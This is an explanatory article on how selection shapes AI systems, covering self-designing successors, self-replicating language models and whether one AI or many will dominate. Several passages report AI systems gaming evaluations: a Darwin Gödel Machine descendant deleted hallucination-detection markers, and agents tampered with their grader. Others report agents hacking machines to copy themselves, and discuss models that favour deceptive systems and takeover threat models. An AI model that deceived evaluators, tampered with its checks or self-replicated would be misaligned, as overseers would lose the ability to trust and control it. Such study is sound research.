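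An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, is harder to classify. Identical copies provide no variation, so selection starts only when people modify them. In their PNAS paper, Müller and colleagues say that selection by so many independent people looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that medieval crops and dog breeds also came from thousands of breeders, whose differing tastes pulled the lineages in different directions.

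Boudry's reply works only where tastes differ. Suppose the people who share modified versions of a model agree only in preferring one that never refuses a request. Versions without refusals would then spread through the whole population. This is not blind selection, because a person decides to make each copy. But nobody controls the overall result, and the original developer cannot recall the weights. Traits could spread through such a population much as they do in an ecosystem, even though breeders do all the selecting.

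Breeders can also select for a trait they cannot see. In a simulated market where Pilgrim and colleagues charged for tokens, accuracy collapsed. Nobody had told the model that reworded the prompts what the market rewarded, yet the surviving prompts contained orders such as "Silence is mandatory". Across all 1,751 agents in the study, accuracy and length had a correlation of 0.82, so selecting for low cost also selected for mistakes. Pilgrim and colleagues compare the result to the selfish behaviour that Hendrycks describes, but stress that no agent was pursuing its own interest.

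A breeder could have caught this fault by checking the answers, but some faults are too rare to catch that way. Müller and colleagues argue that because people can judge complex AI only by its behaviour, they have limited ability to test for rare catastrophic failures. If a model fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses, a test of 10,000 uses has a 90 percent chance of missing the failure. At 100 million uses a day, the model would fail about 1,000 times daily.

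Boudry and Friederich reply that for most of history breeders worked without knowing about genes. They admit that this was risky, since some new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous, but deny that it made selection blind in the way that favours selfishness. They are right that a trait doesn't spread merely because nobody sees it. But the most worrying trait is concealment, which improves a system's score wherever inspectors punish the faults they find.

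### Agreement about uncontrolled reproduction

All sides agree that it would be dangerous for AI systems to reproduce and compete without human control. Boudry and Friederich expect that many generations of such competition would produce systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but thinks some will probably get loose eventually, through accident or malice. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues want AI reproduction to remain under central human control that is "absolute and complete".

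They disagree about how close this situation is, and the breeder–ecosystem distinction doesn't yet give regulators a way to tell. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but say it will be hard to use in governance until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine the agentic system around a model as well as the model's abilities. For an open-weight model, an assessor could start by asking who can make a copy, how much the copies differ and whether anyone can withdraw them.

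## AI systems that design or copy their successors

If AI systems designed their successors, people could still decide which designs received computing power, but not which designs the systems proposed. A dog breeder is in a similar position, deciding which animals reproduce but not choosing their mutations. AI systems have begun designing their successors on a small scale. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, by Lo and Zhao, describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents rewrite their own code, test the variants and keep the successful ones. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when each improved system makes further improvements.

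An AI system would change its successor in a particular direction, and the successor might have almost nothing in common with its parent, whereas mutations in dogs are small and random. More of the change in a population of AI systems could therefore come from the transmission term of the Price equation, which depends on what the systems build.

### A tree of possible programs

Harris models self-design as movement through a tree in which every branching point is a program and the branches lead to the successors it might design. A program m designs a particular successor n with probability Q(n, m). People give m's successors an amount of computing power f(m), which is the program's fitness. The amount of n running in the next generation is then

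Q(n, m) × f(m) × the current amount of m

For example, 100 copies of a program with fitness 2 produce 200 successors. If each successor has design A with probability 0.9 and design B with probability 0.1, then on average 180 will have design A and 20 will have design B. People control the fitness, f, but the design probabilities, Q, follow from how the program runs.

Harris uses a tree because its branches never rejoin. The number of possible programs that fit in one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits. Almost all of them would crash or run forever, but so many remain that a lineage would almost never return to an earlier design. In the usual models of biological evolution, by contrast, a later mutation can undo an earlier one, and the population settles into a stable mix.

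Success in such a tree depends on the fitness of a program's descendants as well as its own. Suppose program A has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B and all its descendants have fitness 1.5. One copy of A leaves three descendants in every later generation, while one copy of B leaves 1.5, then 2.25, then about 3.4, and the number keeps growing. Harris therefore ranks programs by the long-run growth rate of their whole lineage, which he calls the lineage exponent. It is the geometric mean, over many generations, of the lineage's average fitness. A descendant's lineage can never have a higher exponent than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes it.

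### Why fitness need not rise

Without mutation, average fitness never falls. Each generation, it rises by the variance in fitness divided by the average fitness, a standard result in biology called Fisher's fundamental theorem. If two equally common types have fitness 1.2 and 0.8, the variance is 0.04 and average fitness rises from 1 to 1.04.

Redesign removes this guarantee. In Harris's simplest counterexample, each program designs exactly one successor, which is less fit than its parent. Fitness then falls towards zero, and people cannot prevent this by allocating computing power, because each generation contains only one design. Harris accepts that it may seem odd for a capable system to design worse successors, but notes that a temporary decline could be a necessary step towards a much better design.

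Keeping old versions solves the problem under certain conditions. Harris supposes that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only more copies of itself. Say the highest fitness that any program can reach is 2, and one successor in ten is a locked copy. Locked copies with fitness above 1.9 multiply by more than 1.9 each generation. Programs with fitness of 1.9 or less multiply by at most 1.9, and unlocked programs with higher fitness multiply by at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, because a tenth of their successors are locked. The fittest locked copies therefore take over, and average fitness ends up at 1.9 or more. The argument works for any threshold between 1.8 and 2, so the average approaches 2.

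Under a weaker condition, where each program has a one-in-ten chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, Harris can guarantee only that the long-run geometric mean of average fitness stays above a tenth of the maximum, which here is 0.2.

The argument also depends on fitness having an upper limit. Without one, a new program can be so fit that its successors outnumber all the earlier locked copies. If most of those successors are useless, so is much of the population, and this can happen repeatedly.

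A developer could approximate locking by keeping every past version ready to run. But Harris assumes that a program's fitness never changes, whereas an old version may do badly once the tasks change. The guarantee is also about fitness, so it helps people only to the extent that fitness matches what they want. Even if almost every program has close to the maximum fitness, one that causes a catastrophe could do more harm than all the others do good.

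### When deception adds to fitness

Harris then treats fitness as the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who allocate computing power. The two parts evolve independently, so a deceptive system is neither more nor less likely than an honest one to design a capable successor. With locked copies and bounded fitness, total fitness approaches its maximum. Since any reachable level of capability can occur with any reachable level of deception, the total is at its maximum only when both parts are. Selection therefore produces systems that are as capable and as deceptive as possible.

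Suppose capability gives a system a fitness of 2 and successful deception adds 0.5. Deceptive systems then multiply by 2.5 each generation and equally capable honest ones by 2, so the ratio of deceptive to honest systems grows by a factor of 1.25 per generation. If deceptive systems start at 1 percent of the population, they reach half after about 21 generations (ln 99 / ln 1.25). The systems would seem to people to be steadily improving, because the average fitness people assign them would be rising.

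The assumption that the two parts add up affects how fast this happens. A fixed bonus matters less as capability grows.

| Fitness from capability | Fitness with deception | Generations for deceptive systems to go from 1% to half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 21 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 39 |
| 8 | 8.5 | 76 |

If deception instead raised fitness by 25 percent at every level of capability, the answer would be 21 generations in every row. This could happen if more capable systems were also better at deceiving. Deception might also stop helping once honest systems earned the highest possible rating.

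The assumption that capability and deception are independent is more doubtful. Deceiving people reliably takes skill, so the two may well increase together, and deception would then spread along with capability. They could also compete for the same effort. If fooling evaluators lowers a system's capability fitness by 0.2 but adds 0.5 to its total, the total rises from 2 to 2.3, and selection favours systems that are more deceptive and less capable. If it lowers capability fitness by more than 0.5, selection favours honest systems.

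Detection can reverse the result too. If people catch more than 20 percent of deceptive systems in each generation and give the ones they catch no computing power, the average fitness of deceptive systems falls below 2. But the catch rate has to stay above 20 percent, and detection favours the deceptive designs that are hardest to catch. Locking makes this worse because it preserves successful deceptive systems as faithfully as successful honest ones.

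### Objective tests

Harris suggests allocating computing power to AI systems by their performance on a well-defined computational task, with no human judgement involved. Harris claims only that this would remove the pressure to deceive human evaluators, since systems would gain nothing by doing so, and acknowledges that reward hacking would remain.

Lo and Zhao report that one descendant in the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score on an automatic evaluation by removing the markers that researchers used to detect hallucinated tool use, meaning false claims to have used tools. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao also report that in an OpenAI evaluation where agents built themselves a message board, much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

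Someone also has to notice that a test has failed and replace it. A system that hid its exploit would then be copied for longer than one that used it openly, so deceiving people could become useful again. Many things people want from an AI system, such as honest advice, have no well-defined computational test. Objective tests seem most useful for tasks like proving theorems, where a program can check the whole answer.

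Harris calls the model extremely simplified. Its programs do not communicate, form coalitions, merge their code or change how they design successors in response to human actions. The results show what selection would do under stated conditions but do not predict whether or when real systems will meet those conditions.

### Searching faster for the right or wrong target

In Harris's model, the tree sets the quality of each new design. Lo and Zhao instead ask how much faster a population adapts when its members can learn and search. They use the same set-up as the earlier example of the task and the rule of conduct, where a lineage grows fastest if its members choose each action as often as that action succeeds.

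At the start, one action's success rate rises from 40 percent to 60 percent, and only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that suits the new conditions. Lo and Zhao measure how much growth the population loses by behaving wrongly, and count the generations until 99 percent of that loss is gone. The table gives averages over 200,000 simulated histories.

| Type of adaptation | What happens to the poorly suited lineage | Generations |
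|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Its behaviour is fixed, so the well-suited lineage has to outgrow it | 145 |
| Lamarckian | It learns 10% of the remaining distance each generation and passes this on | 22 |
| Agent-directed | It first tries a variant that covers up to half the distance, then learns as before | 6.2 |

After 22 generations, the Lamarckian lineage has 0.9²², or about a tenth, of its original distance left. The loss is roughly proportional to the square of the distance, so about 1 percent of the loss remains. Trying more variants per generation has diminishing returns. With ten variants, an agent-directed lineage needs 3.9 generations. The ranking also requires fast enough learning. In this example, a lineage that learned less than about 8 percent of the distance per generation would have a lower long-run rate of adaptation than natural selection alone.

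The most important result for adversarial selection is that if the evaluator prefers the wrong behaviour, the lineage approaches that behaviour as quickly as it would have approached the right one. Its measured performance improves at the same rate, and trying more variants only makes it reach the wrong behaviour sooner.

In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the mistake, because reproduction depends on actual success and the well-suited lineage is still present. But correcting a small error can take a very long time. If the evaluator aims for 55 percent instead of 60, then once the other lineage has settled at 55 percent, the well-suited lineage grows only about 0.5 percent faster per generation. Starting from one individual in 10,000, it would need about 1,800 generations to reach half the population.

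AI development may lack even this slow correction. If a developer uses the same faulty evaluator to improve systems and to decide which ones to copy, real success no longer determines which are copied. The model also overstates how well search works, since every variant moves towards the evaluator's target and the evaluator always picks the closest one. Real variants can be worse than the systems they came from, and real evaluators make random mistakes as well as systematic ones.

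### When selection favours helping people

In their second model, Lo and Zhao examine whether AI systems that depend on people would evolve to help them. Copies of an AI system either spend some of their resources on serving people, which Lo and Zhao count as aligned behaviour, or spend all of them on making more copies. In most generations, the copies that don't serve people multiply faster. Occasionally, however, a failure of shared weights, hardware or energy supply hits every copy in a lineage at once, and survival then depends largely on which copies people restore.

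If people mostly restore the copies that helped them, helping works like insurance. A lineage grows fastest in the long run with a mixture of aligned and self-directed copies, because the aligned ones carry it through the failures. Let p be the chance of a failure per generation, c the share of resources that helping costs, and s the chance that people restore an aligned copy. They restore a self-directed copy with probability 1 − s. Let a be the lineage's own ability to restore its copies, as a fraction of what people can do. If people offer restoration but no other rewards, selection favours an aligned share of

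p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative. With failures in 2 percent of generations and a cost of 10 percent, the formula gives these shares:

| People's accuracy (s) | No self-restoration (a = 0) | a = 0.1 | a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even in the best case, only a fifth of the copies help people. An AI lineage has almost no reason to help if its capacity to restore itself is a fifth of people's capacity to restore it, and people who are right 85 percent of the time get no help at all. General benefits to humanity don't change this, because if helpful systems make people richer and better able to support AI, selfish lineages receive that support too.

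Selection can also undermine the conditions that made helping people worthwhile. A lineage can put resources into restoring itself, and once this protects it better than helping does, selection favors only self-restoration. A growing AI population can also leave each system with too little human support to matter, even if the technology stays the same. People may also stop distinguishing between systems, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit.

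Some alignment may therefore persist, but at a level too low for people to survive. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 histories that differed only in when failures occurred. Within ten human generations, alignment reached the level people needed in 52 percent of them. In this model, however, AI systems that cannot restore themselves at all cannot drive the human population to zero, because their own numbers collapse as people become fewer.

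Lo and Zhao find that direct control is not an easy solution. When evaluation is imperfect, strong penalties can favour apparent compliance or evasion, and alignment that depends on restrictions may erode after the restrictions end.

These results rely on strong assumptions. In the model, aligned activity increases human population growth and self-directed activity reduces it by assumption, and the simulations use illustrative numbers rather than estimates. The model also has people's willingness to check AI systems evolve over human generations, whereas a real government could require checks within a year. The insurance argument depends on copies acting independently. If all copies of an AI system always did the same thing, as copies with identical weights might well do, a lineage could not spread its risk, and selection would generally favour either complete alignment or none.

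### Replicators without a human selector

For decades, computer scientists have studied programs that copy themselves and undergo selection without an outside program choosing which to copy. In one such system, Tierra, parasites evolved among the programs. Christoph Adami and colleagues described a similar system, Avida, in 1994. Later researchers found that self-copying programs can emerge from simpler programs. In a genetic algorithm, by contrast, the candidates, such as bus timetables, do not copy themselves. An outside program scores them, copies the best and mutates the copies.

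Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, brought this approach to language models. Each small model wrote out a program. The surrounding software then ran the program, which trained a new model to write the same program. Any mistakes the new model made in writing it were mutations that its own successors could inherit.

In the main experiment, 100 models per generation each received the same amount of compute. A model used whatever compute was left after its own training to produce offspring. The software then drew the next generation at random from all the offspring, without scoring the models. Hintze deliberately started with a model that copied itself badly, producing exact copies only 5.5 percent of the time. After 16 generations, the rate was 92 percent. Two mutations accounted for the improvement, and all 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both.

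An earlier version of the experiment shows why Harris looks beyond immediate fitness. In that version, the software chose parents in proportion to how few resources they used to replicate. A mutant that barely trained its successor used extremely few, so it took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring could not replicate, so the population died out in generation 18.

Traits decayed when there was no selection for them. One lineage carried a short story that served no purpose, and over 300 steps the story lost its title and much of its text. Another lineage began with the answers to 100 factual questions and ended with 84. If larger systems behaved the same way, honesty that neither helped nor hurt replication could fade over many generations without any selection against it. This is an extrapolation, since the models were too small to have a trait like honesty.

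Hintze also tested models that copied and mutated their weights directly, which avoids training a new model each time. Many populations accumulated harmful mutations and died out. Twelve populations independently disabled the instruction that caused mutations and from then on made only perfect copies, which made them something like Harris's locked copies. This protected them from harmful mutations but also ended their evolution.

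Model size is the main obstacle to this kind of evolution among capable models. Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pretrained language models, to teach a successor from its own output. The successor learned to copy the self-replicating program almost perfectly, but recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard benchmarks. Teaching it took about three days on a consumer graphics card. Producing a population of 100 somewhat better copies would take about four and a half years on the same card.

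### Copying capable models

Copying an existing model's files is much cheaper than training a successor. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could break into another computer and set up a working copy of a model there without human help. The table excludes runs where the agent refused the task.

| Model | Runs ending in a working copy |
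|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models copied an open-weight Qwen model because they had no access to their own weights. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself, and in one demonstration its copies repeated the process until the model was running on four machines. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so these rates probably understate what the best current models could do under the same conditions.

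Those conditions were easy because each target had no active defences and one simple weakness, which the agents knew where to find. Outside a laboratory, an agent would need to find a vulnerable machine with suitable graphics processors, which Air and colleagues consider the most likely bottleneck. A leading closed model would also have to obtain its own weights and enough hardware to run them.

The test measured what agents could do when told to replicate, not whether they would try unprompted. GPT-5.4 refused in 56 percent of its runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 10 percent. Air and colleagues also cite a December 2025 report in which Britain's AI Security Institute said it had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations.

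Selection cannot act on copies that are identical in every way, but giving them different prompts would be enough, as in the simulated markets described earlier. Hintze suggests that a model could also copy its weights and then retrain the copy on a collection of text that is itself inherited and altered. Each new model could then pass on what it learned and would not need to be trained from scratch. Hintze did not test this and knew of no one who had.

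## How likely one dominant AI is, compared with many

An AI system that can copy itself onto other computers might end up as one of many competitors, or it might get far enough ahead to stop the others. In a unipolar world, one AI system or actor holds decisive power. In a multipolar world, several hold power and none can dominate the rest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines two related terms. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be an AI or a world government. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead big enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. An actor might have this advantage and not use it to form a singleton, and states could form a singleton by treaty without any of them ever having had the advantage.

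*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) counts a world as unipolar only if one actor can act with impunity even when everyone else unites against it. By that test the world has always been multipolar, even just after the Cold War, because other countries and corporations could still check the power of the United States. A company with 90 percent of the AI market would also fail the test if a government could shut it down.

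### What to count

If one company's model runs as five million agents for thousands of customers, many of them rivals, the number of powers depends on whether we count models, agents or customers.

| What we count | Number |
|---|---|
| Developers | 1 |
| Models | 1 |
| Running copies | 5 million |
| Customers | Thousands |
| States that can give the developer orders | One or a few |

Bales's test of who could resist whom in a conflict helps to choose between these counts. If the company can retrain or switch off every agent, its customers compete only as long as it lets them, so the company is the dominant power unless a government can overrule it. If customers have their own copies of the weights and can run them without the company, power is more widely spread.

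The copies could also become a power themselves if they shared a goal and coordinated. Running them separately doesn't rule this out, since OpenAI's cybersecurity agents started in isolated environments and still built a message board.

### The Polarity Problem

In *The Polarity Problem*, a draft from 2023, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how likely a unipolar outcome is once at least one AI exists that has general abilities, plans strategically and seeks power. Their simplest model has two such systems. The leader prepares an attack that would permanently disempower its rival, and the rival prepares a defence. Let A be the time the attack takes to prepare, D the time the defence takes, and L how far the rival lags behind the leader. The outcome is unipolar if

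A < L + D

If the rival is 60 days behind and needs 10 days to prepare its defence, any attack that takes less than 70 days succeeds. The time each system needs to become capable of attacking or defending cancels out, because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume it is the same for both.

An attack is certain to succeed if it takes less time than the lag alone or the defence alone. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think both conditions are fairly likely to hold, partly because of an argument from cybersecurity. Suppose a system has 20 flaws, and an attacker needs to find only one that the defender has missed. If each side finds one flaw at random, the attack fails 5 percent of the time. If each finds 19, the failure rate is the same, because the defender is safe only if both sides missed the same flaw. If both find all 20, the attack always fails. More investment therefore helps the defender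 decisively only when the defender finds nearly all the flaws.

A fuller argument for one dominant AI has four premises. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's models cover all of them except growth.

| Premise | Reason to accept it | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| One actor gets an early lead | Progress may come in sudden jumps | Many developers fill the gaps, and ideas spread or get stolen |
| Growth widens the lead | Better AI does better AI research | Discoveries may get harder to make, and followers can copy |
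| The leader can stop its rivals | Attacking may be quicker than defending | Rivals can retaliate, governments can step in, and everyone needs the same chip makers |
| The leader wants to stop them | A rival could obstruct its goals or attack later | A failed attack could bring sanctions or retaliation |

The early lead is the easiest premise to doubt, because a lead in ideas is hard to keep. Researchers change jobs, and companies study each other's products. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that even training methods a company has found but not yet used can leak or be stolen, which would speed up its competitors.

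### When growth widens a lead

Whether a small lead becomes a large one depends on how strongly capability speeds up its own growth. Let capability R grow at the rate

dR/dt = R^φ

and let two actors start at 1 and 0.9, with no copying between them. The table gives the leader's capability divided by the follower's.

| Time | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
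| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 12 |

With φ = 1, both actors grow exponentially and the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's never changes. With φ = 0.5, the ratio falls towards 1. With φ = 2, the solution is R = 1/(1/R₀ − t), where R₀ is the starting level, so the leader's capability becomes infinite at time 1 and the follower's at time 1.11. Real capability can't become infinite, so the equation must stop applying before time 1.

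The follower reaches each level a fixed time after the leader, 0.11 time units with φ = 2, but the ratio grows faster and faster because the leader advances further and further in that time. Growth therefore matters in a way that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model leaves out. If more capable systems prepare attacks faster, A shrinks while L stays fixed, and A eventually falls below L.

To connect φ with research, let r be the number of times capability doubles each time total research effort doubles. Capability R is then C^r, where C is the effort so far. If AI does all the research, effort accumulates in proportion to R, and R grows at a rate proportional to R^(2 − 1/r). So φ = 2 − 1/r, and growth accelerates in this way only if r is above 1.

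| r | φ | Ratio once the leader has grown 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.11 |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 7.3 |
| No limit | 2 | 112 |

Returns slightly above 1 would not turn a 10 percent lead into dominance. The φ = 2 case is extreme because it assumes that discoveries never get harder to make.

The available data provide little information about r. The research group Epoch AI tested whether a hyperbolic curve, the shape that φ above 1 produces, fits AI progress since 2023. On three of four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. That looks more like a one-time change of speed than self-reinforcing growth. But people did most of the research in that period, so the test is weak evidence about what would happen if AI did it.

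AI's share of the work is rising. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, although the company has not reached full self-improvement. That does not mean they make eight times as many discoveries. Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

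Copying can shrink a lead for a while. Suppose the follower also gains four times the current gap per unit of time by imitating the leader. With φ = 1, the ratio of leader to follower falls towards 1. With φ = 2, it falls to 1.02 by time 0.75, but then rises to 1.18 by time 0.99 and 2.7 by time 0.999. If growth did accelerate as strongly as φ = 2 implies, copying would delay the leader from pulling away but not prevent it.

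### Stopping rivals and wanting to

A leader may have to defeat many rivals. If it had a 92 percent chance of beating each one and the contests were independent, it would have a 66 percent chance of beating five rivals and a 43 percent chance of beating ten. Real contests would not be independent, since a method that disabled the nearest rival would probably work on those further behind. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that a leader attacking several rivals has to divide its resources among them.

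Rivals may also have governments behind them. A cyberattack that disabled a competitor's models would leave its country's army and nuclear weapons in place, and that country could retaliate against the leader's data centres, which would be easy to find. But deterrence can fail. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, points out that rival powers might strike first if a takeover merely looked likely. The leader's own government might also take control of its project, which could make that state the dominant actor.

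Shared suppliers also limit leaders. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train AI, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. A leader cannot expand faster than these companies can deliver, and a government that controls the supply can cut the leader off. But the bottleneck would help a leader that secured the supply for itself.

Even a leader that could win might not attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume it compares the value of winning (V), of failing (F) and of leaving its rival alone (N). It attacks if its chance of success is above

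(N − F)/(V − F)

With V = 100, N = 10 and F = 0, attacking is worthwhile for the leader if its chance of success is above 10 percent. If retaliation lowers F to −100, the chance must be above 55 percent. If failure leaves the leader no worse off than not attacking, any chance of success is enough. Credible retaliation can therefore deter an attack that would probably succeed.

Uncertainty about who is ahead also encourages caution. An AI that suspects a hidden rival is ahead has to worry about being attacked while it prepares its own attack, which makes defense more attractive.

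All these calculations assume a leader that wants power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define the AI they study as one that wants power, so their argument cannot show how likely such an AI is. The desire for power could also come from people. For example, a government might want to stop a foreign AI project even if no AI system sought power.

### How close the leaders are

The best developers' public scores are very close. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, whose top score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. By June 2026, first place had passed from one company to another five times. Google DeepMind took it twice and lost it to OpenAI both times, after 16 and 23 days. The table gives some developers' best scores among models released by early August 2026 and converts each gap into time at 14 points a year.

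| Developer and model | Score | 90% interval | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 0 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 | 4.4 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 152.5–157.1 | 6.7 |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | 152.1–156.6 | 7.0 |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 152.4–155.9 | 7.4 |

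The top two intervals overlap so much that the order could easily be wrong. These scores predate GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2, but the two companies still looked close in November, when Willison (2026) noted that GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly below Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks.

Open-weight models are a few months behind closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding the date when a public closed model first reached each open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

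The lag seems longer in cybersecurity, where a lead would matter most for an attack. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that the best open-weight model matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the British AI institute's estimate of four to seven months.

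These figures measure the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open model matching it. They do not measure how long open models will take to match today's best closed model. *How far behind are open models?* draws this distinction and mentions a bias that can favour closed models, because the first model to pass a threshold has often had a lucky score and evaluators usually test more closed models.

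Customers also have more choice than they did. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding work that built Anthropic's revenue, and competition is spreading beyond OpenAI and Anthropic.

Training a leading model may also take less computing power than people assume. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. About 32,000 H100s, an older type of Nvidia chip, could do that many in three months at 40 percent of their rated speed. Many companies and governments could afford this. But developers also need computing power for experiments and for running their models, so the richest ones keep an advantage.

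Governments can affect the visible gap by delaying releases, although a developer could still use an unreleased model internally. Developers have accepted some government involvement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman recalls that laboratories agreed under the White House Accords to establish safety standards and best practices.

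A close race makes a multipolar outcome more likely only if attacks are slow compared with the gaps between developers. If OpenAI were 20 days behind Anthropic and needed 10 days to prepare a defence, it could stop an attack only if the attack took more than 30 days. A rival 93 days behind, with the same preparation time, could stop only an attack that took more than 103 days. A very capable AI could complete an attack within a gap that looks small to customers.

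### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The data suggest that its progress had sped up sharply. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

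This could be the start of the self-reinforcing growth in the model with φ above 1, or it could have a more ordinary explanation. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This fits the data fairly well. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If gw is right, much of the acceleration is a one-time catch-up, and loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

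Two capability indices, however, stayed on trend while loss did not. METR suggested in a December 5 note that this happened because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning.

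Whether there is one dominant AI or many depends more on whether one developer is accelerating alone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to Pachocki with Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. 机器之心 reports that the curve includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model is well above Fable 5.2. OpenAI's data also include an unreleased model. The ranking of developers by their unreleased models may therefore differ from the public ranking. We can't determine it by comparing loss figures, because developers use different data and split text into different units.

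Pachocki proposed the measure so that developers could agree on limits that none would cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. A shared limit would probably shrink the leader's advantage, because the leader would stop there while others caught up. But Larsen and colleagues warn that a company that saved up unused discoveries could surge ahead if it broke the agreement. Kaplan also objects that a limit on loss ignores reinforcement learning, which a developer could use to keep improving its models without crossing the limit.

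### Estimates of the odds

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein chose the numbers in their draft to show how their model works and asked no forecasters, so the resulting probabilities are not forecasts. In one example, someone confident that the lag will last months while attacks and defences take days would give a unipolar outcome a probability of at least 92 percent. In another, the lag averages 15 units of time, attacks average 30 and defences average 3. The probability is then about 0.3 percent if lag and attack time have standard deviations of 3, and about 20 percent if those standard deviations are 10.

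*Multipolar AI is Underrated* observes that most of the plausible scenarios people have written in which general AI arrives soon are unipolar, dominated by either a government-backed project or an AI that escapes control. People may write these scenarios because a story with one powerful AI is easier to tell, rather than because that outcome is more likely.

Evidence from late 2026 shows that several developers and states hold power and that none of them could defy all the others, but it doesn't support a firm conclusion about the future. A forecast would need an estimate of how long it would take to permanently disable a serious rival, and tests in which agents break into weakly defended computers are far too limited to provide that estimate. The public data on gaps and growth therefore don't justify a probability close to 0 or 1.

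### Why people prefer one or many

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a world with many powerful AIs to one with a single dominant AI. If each powerful AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values, a single dominant AI gives people a 10 percent chance of a good outcome, while in a large population about a tenth of the systems would share those values. People could also join coalitions, as small countries do.

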